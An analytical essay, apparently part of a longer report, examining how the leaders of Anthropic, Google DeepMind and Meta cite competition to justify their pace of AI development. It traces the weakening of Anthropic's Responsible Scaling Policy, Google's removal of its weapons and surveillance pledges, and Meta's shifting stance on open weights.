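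The best evidence for the theory is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), its published rules on which safeguards its models need as they become more capable. Anthropic (2026), announcing the policy's third version, says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the first, which came out in September 2023. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis on the blog of the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund count 11 other companies with such frameworks, and note that the frameworks served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. Governments also played a part. Britain asked companies for their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023, and 16 companies promised governments in Seoul the next May that they would write one. By then, Anthropic had already published a policy that the others could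 copy.

In the November essay, Amodei concedes "a real tension" in the theory. A leading company can do more to raise the others' standards, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". He says Anthropic has surely made many mistakes in handling this tension, but that its record validates the strategy overall. He doesn't estimate the size of either effect. The benefits are much better documented than the harm, because outsiders can count safety frameworks more easily than the training runs that a rival brought forward in response to a new Claude.

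It is also unclear how large a lead the theory requires. Amodei writes in a footnote that the race to the top still works to some extent for a company that isn't leading. Yet Anthropic's response to a set of commitments that companies signed at the White House in September 2026 included the remark "you can't do safety from second place". *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a list of nine complaints about the company by Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, that includes this remark. Amodei replied that Anthropic could have handled it better. A leading company can give up part of its lead to be careful if it would keep some of its influence in second place. Otherwise, any delay that costs it the lead defeats its own purpose, and a race to the top requires the same speed as an ordinary race.

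### China, from opponent to obstacle

Amodei has been consistent on chips, as he told his Davos audience. In July 2023 he advised a Senate subcommittee to secure the AI supply chain so that the United States would keep its lead. In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he proposed that a coalition of democracies seek a clear advantage by scaling up quickly and by blocking or delaying their adversaries' access to chips. So before DeepSeek's success in January 2025, he was already worried about authoritarian states and wanted democracies to move fast.

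He responded to that success within days, in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. He argued that DeepSeek's models were roughly what the falling cost of AI would predict, came close to American models seven to ten months older, and were no reason to give up on export controls. He expected AI smarter than almost all humans to need millions of chips and to arrive in 2026 or 2027. If China could get that many chips, both countries would have such systems, and China might put more of its talent and money into military uses. If it could not, only the United States and its allies would have them, at least for a time. Even a temporary lead might then become a lasting one, because AI can help build better AI.

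Amodei wrote that he didn't see DeepSeek's researchers as adversaries, and that the problem was the government they answered to. He also wrote that export controls were not a way to avoid competing, since American companies would still need better models than Chinese companies. In Scott and Lyman's terms this is a justification, because he presented staying ahead as good in itself and did not blame China for preventing a slowdown he wanted.

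In March 2025, at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank in New York, he warned that some of the industry's secrets were a few lines of code worth $100 million. He was sure that people were trying to steal them, thought they might be succeeding, and asked the government for help. This complicates the case for speed, because if China can steal what American companies discover, faster American progress also speeds up China's. Better security may then do more for the American lead than another training run.

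*The Adolescence of Technology*, the essay he previewed at Davos, gives China a different role. He calls the idea of stopping or substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable". If one company doesn't build it, he argues, others will do so nearly as fast, and if every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would carry on because nobody could enforce a deal with them. He sees one way to slow down a little. Export controls could hold the autocracies back for a few years, and the democracies could use that margin to build AI more carefully, with industry standards and regulation managing the race among their own companies.

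For Amodei, China had been an opponent to beat and was now also an obstacle to something he wanted. He proposed the same remedy as before, but gave it a second purpose. Later in 2026, when Anthropic explained its position on open weights, the release of a model's trained parameters for anyone to download, Amodei again stressed the danger of authoritarian governments building AI, as the programmer Simon Willison noted on his blog.

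### What the scaling policy promised

The RSP defined levels of capability and the safeguards each level required. Anthropic would pause if a model reached the next level before the safeguards were ready. The RSP's promises did not mention China. Anthropic later described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk "below acceptable levels".

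There was always an exception for the conduct of others, and it grew with each major version. Williams and Freund trace the changes:

- **September 2023:** Anthropic might loosen its own limits in an "extreme emergency", for instance if a clearly bad actor was scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent.
- **October 2024:** It might lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of its thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection. It would then also press the American government to act.
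- **February 2026:** It drops the promise to pause, and will adopt the strongest safeguards only if other companies do or if it has a clear lead.

The first exception applied to bad actors. The second applied to any competitor with weaker safeguards, which by 2024 was an ordinary commercial possibility. In the third version, the exception has become the default. Williams and Freund write that Anthropic used to start from a high level of protection and reserve the right to go lower, but now starts lower and may go higher.

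The February 2026 change applied to future safeguards, and Anthropic kept its existing ones. The most important is ASL-3, a package it activated in May 2025 that includes filters to block help with chemical and biological weapons and protection against the theft of model weights. Anthropic still promises to maintain ASL-3 whatever others do. It moved the stricter requirements into a separate column of recommendations for the whole industry, and writes in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

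One of the requirements that moved is Security Level 4, a standard from the research institute RAND meant to stop states from stealing a model's weights. Moving it is hard to reconcile with Amodei's warning about spies eleven months earlier. If the worst outcome is a Chinese lead, guarding the weights against China is useful even if no American competitor does the same. Anthropic could answer that a thief would turn to the least protected company. That is true if the companies' models are similar, but less so if Anthropic's are the best.

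In exchange, the company promised more openness. It must now publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, including models it uses only internally if they add significant risk. It must also publish a roadmap of safety goals, against which it grades itself. If Anthropic decides to go ahead partly because its model adds little to the risk that others already create, the risk report must be approved by both its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to protect the company's mission.

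### When Anthropic says it would delay

An appendix to the policy describes three situations in which competitors' conduct would oblige Anthropic to act. The first two apply only to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields that matter to international security.

| Situation | What Anthropic would need to know | What it promises |
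|---|---|---|
| It is in the lead | It has such a model, or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor soon will | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Its competitors are careful | There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, now or soon, can make that argument | To match or exceed their reduction of risk, and to delay until it can |
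| One competitor has a better safeguard | The safeguard is a significant improvement, and Anthropic could copy it at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

Anthropic has put this conditional restraint in writing, which is more than Amodei offered Hassabis on stage. But the table omits the most likely situation, in which Anthropic is level with two competitors and only one of them is careful. Neither promise of delay would then apply. The first requires a clear lead, which a single fast competitor can prevent, and the second requires every competitor to have strong safeguards, so a single careless company anywhere in the world releases Anthropic from it.

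Uncertainty also favours going ahead. The promises depend on "clear" or "strong" evidence about models that competitors keep secret, and Anthropic admits in the appendix that it will often lack this information and have to use its best judgment. Outsiders have even less information and could hardly tell whether the conditions for a promise had been met. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, has described this part of the policy as a signal of intentions and not a robust solution to the coordination problem. He thinks its benefits and drawbacks are both small.

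In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks appropriate, even if its *Responsible Scaling Policy* doesn't require it. Anthropic (2026) notes on its updates page that this was already true. However, every company has this freedom, and competitors can't rely on a company to use it. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), from 8 July, still has an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

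### The argument about the least careful developer

Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, explained the change to *Time* magazine. He said that with AI advancing so quickly, the company didn't feel it made sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

Anthropic argues at greater length in the policy that the risk from all developers together is what matters to society. If one developer paused to build safeguards while others went on without strong ones, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and more careful developers could no longer study safety or benefit the public. Anthropic adds that this has not yet happened but looks likely enough to prepare for. By its own account, the company gave up its promise because of what competitors might do, and it did not say which competitors.

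One weakness in the argument is that the fastest remaining developer would set the pace, and that need not be the one with the weakest protections. In February 2026 the companies best placed to lead in Anthropic's absence included Google DeepMind, which had a framework modelled on Anthropic's and a chief executive whom Amodei had just praised. A pause might have let a somewhat less careful company take the lead, which would have been a real harm but a smaller one than the policy describes.

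A company that paused training also probably wouldn't soon lose its ability to do safety research, because it could still study its existing models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei called current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what can go wrong. The company might still lose the money and staff that research needs to a competitor that was moving faster. That commercial pressure limits how long a pause could last, but it doesn't rule out a short one.

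Anthropic's announcement gave three reasons for the rewrite, and competition was part of only one of them. First, the company had found it hard to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but even a long laboratory trial had not shown that the risk was high. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, some of the later safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve. Anthropic cited RAND's judgment that its highest security standard is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from the national security community. That would be true even without competitors, but their presence means that Anthropic could fall behind if it waited until the standard became possible.

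Karnofsky's defence is franker than the official one. He has written that Anthropic could not have met the old requirements for the next levels without pausing, perhaps for years, and that its leaders thought it reasonably likely that models would reach those levels within two years. He felt enormous pressure inside the company to conclude that models lacked the dangerous abilities, because the opposite conclusion would have forced a pause. He doesn't think anyone made an unreasonable call, but he argues that without the threat of a forced pause, the company can assess risks honestly. He also expects that pausing alone today would make Anthropic look alarmist and help its competitors raise money and hire.

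His point about honesty is strong, and it persuaded some critics. Williams and Freund's first reaction was rather negative, but they concluded that it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to leave in place promises it won't follow. They had already thought it unlikely that Anthropic would pause. They still object that if no one can act alone, as the company says, Anthropic should push harder for rules that bind everyone, and they found that its efforts fell short of what that argument implies.

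Karnofsky's defence still has a weakness, because a promise to stop is only worth making if it holds when stopping would hurt the company. Anthropic withdrew this one as it became clear that stopping would. Karnofsky replies that the RSP always allowed for revision, and accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. But that impression helped the company's reputation and hiring for more than two years, and under Anthropic's own theory of the race to the top, the policy was supposed to work through those benefits.

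The same theory predicts that weaker promises will spread too. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* describes a cycle in which looser commitments speed up development, which gives every company a reason to loosen its commitments again. OpenAI's framework may be an example. In April 2025, six months after Anthropic widened its exception, OpenAI wrote that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Nothing shows that OpenAI took the idea from Anthropic, and any company's lawyers might have thought of it.

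Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows the industry closely, makes a more basic criticism. He credits Anthropic with bold stands and a relatively strong safety culture, but considers that culture inadequate. A company, he writes, can be the best of the available alternatives and still be "insufficient to meet the moment". He thinks Anthropic's approach looks good if AI safety mainly requires competence and care, but that things look grim for everyone if it requires much more. This matters for version 3 because so many of its promises are relative to what competitors do, and matching even careful competitors might not make Anthropic safe enough.

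### Two comparisons

At Davos in January 2026, Amodei was very confident that he and Hassabis could settle the competition between them if chip sales to China stopped. Five weeks later, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause because of what other developers might do. These positions seem to conflict on whether competition among American companies is manageable.

Both statements can be true. Chip sales had not stopped, so the condition he set in January had not been met. His essay that month relied on standards and regulation to manage the race at home, but Anthropic complained in its February announcement that Washington had turned towards competitiveness and growth. On this reading, Anthropic was responding in February to events that were not going the way he had said in January they could.

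The policy treats every competitor alike, without January's distinction between China as the main obstacle and American competitors as people one could deal with. If Anthropic had kept that distinction, it could have offered to match Google and OpenAI in a delay, or to restore its promise once export controls had given the United States a lead of some agreed length. Karnofsky, who wrote the policy, doesn't share Amodei's confidence. He doesn't see the race as a coordination problem, because he thinks some companies not far behind the frontier would see a pause by others as an opportunity. He declined to name those companies, so they can't respond to the claim.

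A departing employee's description of the rivalry fits February better than January. Jacob Coxon, who resigned in September 2026 after three years of research at Anthropic and OpenAI, said the two companies were more focused on beating each other and global competitors than on safety, Fortune (2026) reported. He is one witness, and he was explaining why he had quit, but he had seen both companies from the inside.

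The March 2023 letter asked for a six-month pause. In September 2026, Amodei wrote that the idea of pausing or slowing "made little sense back then". He says the question was always what anyone would do with the extra time. By his account, models could not yet act coherently in the world or deceive people in any significant way, so studying their dangers was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk now that the models are worth studying.

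If a pause has no use, it would be pointless even if China, Google and everyone else agreed to it, whereas the argument about adversaries assumes that a pause would be useful but others won't join. A person could consistently hold both views about 2023. But anyone who thought a pause had no use then cannot also claim that he would gladly have slowed down if his rivals had.

The first reason also can't explain why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in 2026. Under that promise, the company would have used the time to finish the missing safeguards. Models had also advanced by February 2026. In announcing version 3, Anthropic itself pointed out that they could now browse the web, run code and carry out multi-step tasks. The company gave up its promise just as a pause was becoming useful by Amodei's standard, and seven months before he argued in public for slowing down.

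His account of 2023 is also open to question. In the same essay, he writes that more time would allow the public debate society needs. Time could be used for that debate regardless of how capable the models were. Legislators were only starting to think about AI in 2023, and another six months might have helped them. His best answer is that people debate a danger badly before they can see it.

In November 2026, Amodei called stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable" and gave three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, the technology has great benefits, and he believes it can be built safely. Each reason supports the conclusion separately, which makes his case stronger but also makes it harder to say what would change his mind. A verified agreement with China would remove only the first reason. Five months earlier, his company had called for an "option to slow or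 temporarily pause frontier AI development", according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*. The two positions are compatible, but the emphasis had shifted.

He also wrote in brackets that if Anthropic ever came to believe that AI could not be built safely, "we would stop". This promise does not depend on what rivals do, and the company had declined in February to make that kind of commitment. The bar for stopping is much higher than the old one, which applied to a single model whose safeguards were not ready, and the promise comes with no threshold or procedure. Still, if he means it, he would stop at some level of danger even if China and everyone else kept going. The argument from adversaries then depends on how large the danger is, and Anthropic no longer has the written rule it once had for deciding when it was too large.

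### "Not a safe AI company"

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The statement says that Anthropic warns of the dangers of self-improving AI, including concentrated power and a loss of human control, "yet races to build it first". It accuses the company of using its reputation for safety to court investors, employees and the public while it "quietly weakened its safety pledges" and lobbied for rules that suit it. It concludes that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". More than 1,000 people signed within a week, according to the Center's own newsletter, *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

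Anthropic usually explains its pace by pointing to its rivals, but the signatories accuse Anthropic itself of racing. They acknowledge in their introduction that its rivals are racing too, and single it out because it alone presents itself as a safety company. *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the nonprofit's supporting case includes the change of February 2026 and the complaint that Anthropic describes self-improving AI to the public as a danger and to investors as an advantage.

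Anthropic did weaken its pledges, but not quietly. It announced the new policy on its website, Kaplan discussed it with a national magazine, and Karnofsky published a long defence. The claim that it races is better supported. Calvin's list from October includes deals for $500 billion of computing power, heavy spending on speeding up AI research, and the 26% of AI development tasks that Claude now leads. Amodei answered that these were ordinary business and came before his call for a slower pace. He defended the new RSP as necessary for flexibility and listed costly steps Anthropic had taken for safety in the past year, such as adopting strict biological safeguards, delaying the release of a model called Mythos, and refusing to sell to companies based in China. Mowshowitz agrees that these steps cost the company a good deal, but thinks it had little choice in several cases.

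Anthropic seems not to have answered the statement point by point. A spokesperson told Nolan, who was writing about the company's break with its former allies, that it had sought to create a race to the top by showing "that it's possible to build AI carefully and succeed commercially". The reply leaves out the promise to pause. Amodei came closer to answering the statement in his essay that month, denying that the race to the top means rushing to build safe AI before others can build the unsafe kind.

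Some of the signatories have interests of their own, including a co-founder of Elon Musk's xAI who now runs another AI company and a co-founder of Hugging Face, which hosts open-weight models. The signatories also disagree about pace. Nate Soares, who wants an international halt to the development of superhuman AI, signed the same text as Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, said that the coalition's members agree on very little but all see a threat in a company that "convinces itself its own dominance is the greater good".

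## Why do Google DeepMind and Meta draw different lessons from the same competition?

Musk, Altman and Amodei each helped start a company as a counterweight to one that was already ahead. Hassabis had no such rival when he co-founded DeepMind in 2010, because hardly anyone else was trying to build AGI. Zuckerberg reached the frontier later and had the profits of Facebook and Instagram to spend. By 2026 both men described the same contest, in which a few rich companies copied each other's advances within months and Chinese developers followed. Hassabis said the contest made him go faster than he wanted, while Zuckerberg said speed was good and the contest was another reason to move fast.

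### Hassabis's wish for more time

Hassabis was calling for caution before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and he has become more specific since:

- **November 2022:** "I would advocate not moving fast and breaking things," he tells *Time*, a few weeks before ChatGPT comes out. He likens some people in his field to experimentalists who "don't realize they're holding dangerous material". Perrigo (2025) recalls the conversation in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*.
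- **February 2025:** At a summit in Paris, he tells Axios (2025) that the more AI becomes a race, the harder it is to keep safe. Any set of rules "has to be international", he says, but he has no particular plan for getting countries to agree.
- **August 2025:** Given the choice, he tells *The Guardian*, he would have kept AI "in the lab for longer" and worked on more projects like AlphaFold, the protein-predicting system that won him a share of Nobel Prize. Briefly's *Demis Hassabis on our AI future* reproduces the remark.
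- **January 2026:** He tells Emily Chang at Davos that it was "always my dream" for developers to collaborate "in a scientific way" as AGI came close, according to the longer quotation in *Hassabis on the future of AI*.
- **April 2026:** He tells the interviewer Cleo Abram that in his ideal world the best scientists would work together in "a kind of CERN-like effort" and make sure they understood each step. That might take "a decade or even two decades longer", he says in the transcript on Versolexis, and he thinks it would make sense.
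- **June 2026:** He says that AGI is arriving in "the most ferocious competitive environment" in history and that he fears a "race to the bottom" among the top laboratories, Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) reports.
- **July 2026:** People can solve the technical risks only if they give themselves time, writes Hassabis, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, and at present they don't, because "we are locked in" a race that is both commercial and geopolitical.

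The 2022 remark is the best evidence that he means it. The public did not yet see OpenAI as ahead of Google, so he had no need to make excuses for falling behind. In 2026 he has blamed the same two pressures each time, the commercial race and the rivalry between countries, without singling anyone out. He said "fair play to OpenAI" when he told Abram how ChatGPT had set off the race.

But Hassabis has asked for two different things. Leaving AI in the laboratory would delay its release, while a CERN-like project would slow the research itself. A company could withhold its models from the public for years while training bigger ones as fast as it could, with fewer outsiders watching. Hassabis also sees advantages in early release. He told Abram that the public now uses models perhaps three to six months behind the laboratories' best, which lets society get used to AI in steps, and that millions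 of users find faults that a company's own testers miss. Keeping AI in the laboratory, as he wished in the *Guardian* interview, would sacrifice these benefits, but a slower joint project that released models along the way could preserve most of them.

Google's restraint before ChatGPT is also weaker evidence of caution than it looks. *AI Will Be ’10 Times Bigger Than the Industrial Revolution’* (Crouse, 2025) reports that Hassabis also told *The Guardian* that leading laboratories already had similar systems but held them back because of limitations such as hallucinations, the false statements that chatbots make with confidence. He didn't think anyone had "fully understood, including OpenAI," how much people would get out of them, and he drew "an interesting lesson" about being too close to one's own technology. He can regret the race and still admit that Google misjudged the demand. But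 if Google kept its chatbot in the laboratory partly because it didn't know that people wanted one, the delay doesn't show much about what it would have done had it known.

### Pride in a faster Google

In response to ChatGPT, Google declared its own "code red" in December 2022, and the next April it merged its two AI laboratories, Google Brain and DeepMind, under Hassabis. He said they merged because even Google didn't have enough computing power for two frontier projects. He was speaking in Fortune's *How Demis Hassabis is leading Google through an innovator’s dilemma* (2026), an interview recorded at the same Davos meeting where he wished for a slower pace. After the merger, his teams spent a year to 18 months rebuilding Google's systems so that each new model could quickly reach Search, YouTube and Chrome.

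He told the magazine that he was "very proud" of "getting the shipping culture going" and "shipping things fast", and he thought Google could reach "even faster velocity". He said of AI's threat to Google's search business that "if we don't disrupt ourselves, someone else will". He also said Google was trying to be rigorous about what it released, and that he hoped it had the balance right.

Hassabis described quick shipping as a return to the "golden era" of Google 10 or 15 years earlier, long before ChatGPT. This goes beyond pride in competing well in a race he dislikes. In his description, speed is a virtue that Google had lost, and OpenAI only reminded the company of it. In Scott and Lyman's terms, he offers an excuse when asked about risk and comes close to a justification when asked about Google.

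Two months before the interview, Google's Gemini 3 model had done so well that OpenAI declared its "code red". That lead gave Hassabis a chance to slow down, but he talked about building momentum instead. This didn't break any promise, because nobody had agreed to slow down with him and his lead was small. Still, it suggests that he would need a much bigger lead, or a firm agreement, before he acted on his preference for a slower pace.

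Hassabis was in a hurry before he had competitors. He told Fortune that DeepMind's founders "wanted to be the first company to build artificial general intelligence", and that he sold the company to Google in 2014 because Google's computing power would "accelerate our progress". The sale helped prompt the founding of OpenAI, and Hassabis accepts some responsibility. He thinks that AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, fired the "starting gun" for the modern AI era, and that OpenAI's founders watched the match and "wanted a piece of that action". The match can't have been the reason they founded OpenAI, which they had announced three months earlier, but DeepMind's success did attract the competitors that Hassabis now gives as his reason for speed.

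Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and Alphabet, has explained the company's pace differently. When Microsoft put OpenAI's technology into its search engine in February 2023, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said of Google that he wanted people to know that "we made them dance". Pichai answered in a Bloomberg interview the following year that a company can go wrong by listening to outside noise and dancing to someone else's music. On an earnings call in July 2024, he told investors that the risk of underinvesting in AI was "dramatically greater" than the risk of overinvesting. That December, according to CNBC, he told employees that the stakes were high and that Google had to move faster.

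Pichai was reassuring shareholders and staff, who want to hear that Google sets its own course, while Hassabis was mostly answering questions about safety. Still, the two accounts don't fit together well. If Google chose its pace because investing heavily was the better bet, it had a choice. Pichai was also Hassabis's superior, so when Hassabis says he would support a pause, he is speaking for himself, and Google would stop only if Pichai and the board agreed.

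### Google's promises about weapons and surveillance

On 4 February 2025 Google removed from its AI principles a list of four things it would not pursue, and its leaders gave competition as a reason. Pichai had published the principles in June 2018, after employees protested against a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage. The list covered technologies likely to cause overall harm, weapons, surveillance that violates international norms, and anything that contravenes international law and human rights. Google replaced it with a promise of human oversight, testing, and respect for "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights".

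Hassabis explained the change in a blog post with James Manyika, a senior vice president at Google. They wrote that a global competition for AI leadership was under way as geopolitics grew more complex. They argued that democracies should lead in AI, and that companies and governments that share democratic values should work together on AI that, among other things, supports national security. About a week later, Hassabis told Axios in Paris that a race makes AI harder to keep safe.

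The old list limited what Google would build but not how fast, so its removal doesn't contradict his wish for a slower pace. But here too, someone else's conduct became Google's reason for dropping a limit on its own. Rivalry with China could justify building military systems for democracies. It is a poor argument for dropping the promise on surveillance, because the case for democratic leadership depends on democracies refusing to spy on people as authoritarian states do.

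American competitors may explain more. Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI had all opened their models to American defence work in late 2024, so Google was the exception among large American developers. The change was also a personal reversal for Hassabis, who, when he sold DeepMind to Google, had obtained a pledge that its technology would not go into weapons. A person may reasonably change his mind about defence in eleven years, especially after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, but the pledge did not hold, and it was the kind that is meant to hold even when competitors don't make it.

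Some of Google's other choices are evidence against the claim that competition left Hassabis no choice. In March 2025 the company released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its best model, and published the model card, which describes a model's tests and limits, about three weeks later. In his July 2026 essay, Hassabis listed publishing model cards among the practices that every frontier laboratory should adopt. Waiting for the card would have delayed the release by about three weeks at most.

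His hope for scientific collaboration has met a similar obstacle. He told Axios in Paris that Google was a "huge proponent" of open science, and that its publishing "makes progress go faster". Two months later the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had begun holding back some papers on generative AI for six months so that rivals couldn't use them. Semafor reported that by January 2026 the industry's retreat from open research had become one of the limits on how quickly AI could advance. People who want a slower field might welcome this retreat, but it moves the field further from anything like CERN, which was built on sharing results.

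### Zuckerberg's case for speed

Zuckerberg doesn't say that he would rather go slower. His first long statement on the subject was *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, a letter published with Meta's Llama 3.1 model on 23 July 2024, two days before Altman's article about democratic and authoritarian AI. By "open source" he meant mainly open weights. He argued that they let other businesses control their own models, spread the benefits and power of AI more widely, and keep Meta from depending on a competitor's closed system, as it had long depended on Apple's phones.

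Zuckerberg brought up China in the letter to answer people who wanted American companies to keep their models closed so that China couldn't have them. He replied that this wouldn't work, because America's adversaries are good at espionage and a model fits on a thumb drive. He wrote that closed models would leave the best AI with a few big companies and those adversaries, while start-ups and universities went without. Amodei was also worried about theft, but he asked the government to help guard the secrets, while Zuckerberg concluded that there was little point in keeping them.

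Mark Zuckerberg has explained Meta's spending in commercial terms. On a podcast in September 2025, he said it would be "very unfortunate" to misspend "a couple of hundred billion dollars", but that he saw more risk in building too slowly. If superintelligence (AI well beyond human ability) came in three years and Meta had prepared for five, he said, the company would be "out of position" on the most important technology in history (Fortune, 2025). He had made the same argument to Bloomberg in July 2024, the same week Pichai made it to investors. The argument concerns only the risk to Meta, and people outside the company would not necessarily be worse off if Meta arrived two years late.

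In July 2026, Zuckerberg argued in *The Wall Street Journal* that the question is who will have access to superintelligence, not whether it will exist, according to the Washington Examiner's *Zuckerberg frames AI superintelligence as the great democratizer* (2026). Altman's first email to Musk started from the same premise, that AI is coming anyway. *The New York Times* interviewed Zuckerberg the same week, and he complained that the other laboratories' talk was "overwhelmingly filled with doom" but didn't name any of them, Knapp (2026) reported in *Mark Zuckerberg Is 'Skeptical' of Silicon Valley Approach to AI*. He also said that controlling AI tightly would be "abandoning our values", as quoted in The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, had just signed the letter to Washington described in that headline.

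Zuckerberg set out his argument on 10 August in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, an essay of about 6,500 words. He writes that he doesn't understand why people who expect AI to destroy most jobs "would rush to build that future". He argues that no single superintelligence could be good to everyone, because people want incompatible things. He concludes that safety has to come from a balance of power, in which many people and companies have strong AI and keep each other in check. In his example, someone who alone had a superintelligent lawyer would win in court even when wrong, but justice would improve if everybody had one.

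Hassabis considers competition dangerous because it rushes laboratories past the point where they understand their models, and he wants them to coordinate. Zuckerberg considers it a safeguard that stops any laboratory from gaining too much power, and he suspects that coordination would put that power in fewer hands. He writes that the most dangerous course would be for leading laboratories to train powerful models and keep them for themselves. Hassabis regrets that AI didn't stay in the laboratory longer, but by Zuckerberg's reasoning that would have been the greatest risk.

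Zuckerberg's example of lawyers suits his argument because a trial has two equal sides and a judge. A biological attack has no judge or equal sides, and a defender with the same AI as the attacker may still need months to make a vaccine. He acknowledges that history offers little guidance on this risk and proposes to change course if harmful cases begin to appear, which would be reasonable for harms that start small.

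His balance of power also doesn't require speed. If everyone got the superintelligent lawyer in 2036 instead of 2029, the courts would be just as fair. He has two other reasons for wanting it sooner. The first is that people would get the benefits earlier, including cures for diseases, which would be a reason to move fast even without rivals. The second is competition. He writes that AI is probably "the most competitive industry in history" and that even a two-month lead is "incredibly valuable", so a policy that delayed American models by a month could put American leadership at risk.

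Like other executives, Zuckerberg says that competitors leave him no choice. He relies on this argument most when he discusses AI that improves itself, the activity that worries other executives most. He writes that any laboratory that doesn't give its AI substantial computing power for this purpose will "inherently fall behind", so Meta must do some of it to stay competitive, while committing most of its computing power to people's own goals.

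### Open weights, on and off

Zuckerberg has changed Meta's policy on open weights twice. In July 2024 he called openness the way forward. A year later he wrote in a letter on "personal superintelligence" that superintelligence was "now in sight" (SiliconANGLE, *Zuckerberg outlines Meta’s vision for AI superintelligence*, 2025). He added that it would bring new safety concerns, so Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source". Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful about what we choose to open-source’*, read this as a sign that the company might retreat from open releases. Meta did retreat, releasing its Muse Spark model without downloadable weights. In the August 2026 essay, Zuckerberg announced that Meta would "resume releasing some open source models soon".

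In April 2024, Mark Zuckerberg told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that Meta would stop releasing models openly if their abilities changed qualitatively and release no longer seemed responsible. A developer who believed in 2025 that superintelligence was close could say that those conditions had been met.

Meta also had a business reason. It had delayed the largest version of Llama 4 by months, and Llama's troubles had reportedly led Zuckerberg to question whether to keep releasing open models at all, according to Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg shares a confusing vision for AI 'superintelligence'*. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, later called Llama 4 a "disappointment" that "wasn't amazing at anything", as Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world’s too busy to help* noted in January 2026. A company that is behind gains users and goodwill by giving its models away,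 but it has more reason to charge for them once it is spending hundreds of billions of dollars to get ahead.

The reason he gave for resuming makes the business explanation more likely. If safety had stopped the releases, one would expect him to explain what had made them safe again, particularly as models had become more capable in the meantime. Instead, he wrote that Meta could resume "now that Meta Superintelligence Labs are up and running", which is a fact about the company's organisation. However, he promised only "some" models, and Meta began with a weaker one, which is compatible with being careful. According to a Bloomberg report republished by Jewish World Review, Meta first released the weights of a system called Muse Glimmer and planned to do the same for a version of the stronger Muse Spark.

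Zuckerberg has also drawn opposite conclusions from the fact that competitors catch up quickly. In 2024 he wrote that releasing a model gives little away, because the field is so competitive that others have something nearly as good. In 2026 he wrote that competitors absorb innovations within months, so every month of lead is precious. Meta could reconcile the two by releasing weights a few months late, once the lead has gone. But Zuckerberg used competition to justify sharing in 2024 and hurrying in 2026, each time when it suited what Meta was about to do. He told a reporter that he published the 2026 essay when he did because Meta was "very close to having substantially stronger models" (Heath, 2026, *Zuckerberg on his pro-AI manifesto*).

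In *Mark Zuckerberg's race to the bottom*, Yank-Jacobs (2026) sees this as an old habit. He writes that Zuckerberg defended his decisions about social media with high-minded reasons that changed with the political climate, whereas Altman and Amodei at least have a long record of worrying about AI. The criticism is fair about Zuckerberg's reasons, but his position on pace has hardly changed.

### A promise that events can test

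Hassabis has said what he would do under a stated condition, so he could be proved wrong. If the other big developers offered to pause and Google kept training, everyone would know that his "I think so" had meant nothing. His preference also bears on choices Google makes alone, such as whether to finish a model card before a launch, so critics can compare his words with his conduct even while the condition is unmet.

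Rivals' actions can't expose Zuckerberg in this way, because he has never said he would slow down if they did. He comes closest in the August essay, which says that American laboratories may sometimes extend their lead by more than a few months, and that taking more time "may lead to safer solutions". He doesn't say which laboratories he means, how long the lead would have to be, or what Meta would do. Critics can therefore accuse Hassabis of hypocrisy much more easily than they can Zuckerberg, but only because Hassabis accepts a standard that Zuckerberg rejects. Zuckerberg's claims should be tested instead by whether spreading powerful AI widely makes people safer.

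Zuckerberg nevertheless says he has done something that Hassabis only wishes for. In a post that September, Zuckerberg (2026) wrote that Meta had delayed Muse for several months to work on safety and security, and "didn't call for everyone else to do this before we would". If so, Meta accepted a delay several times longer than the one he had said could endanger American leadership five weeks earlier. The delay may have done Meta little harm, since the company was not in the lead and needed the time to improve its models anyway. But it still counts against the claim that no company can wait.

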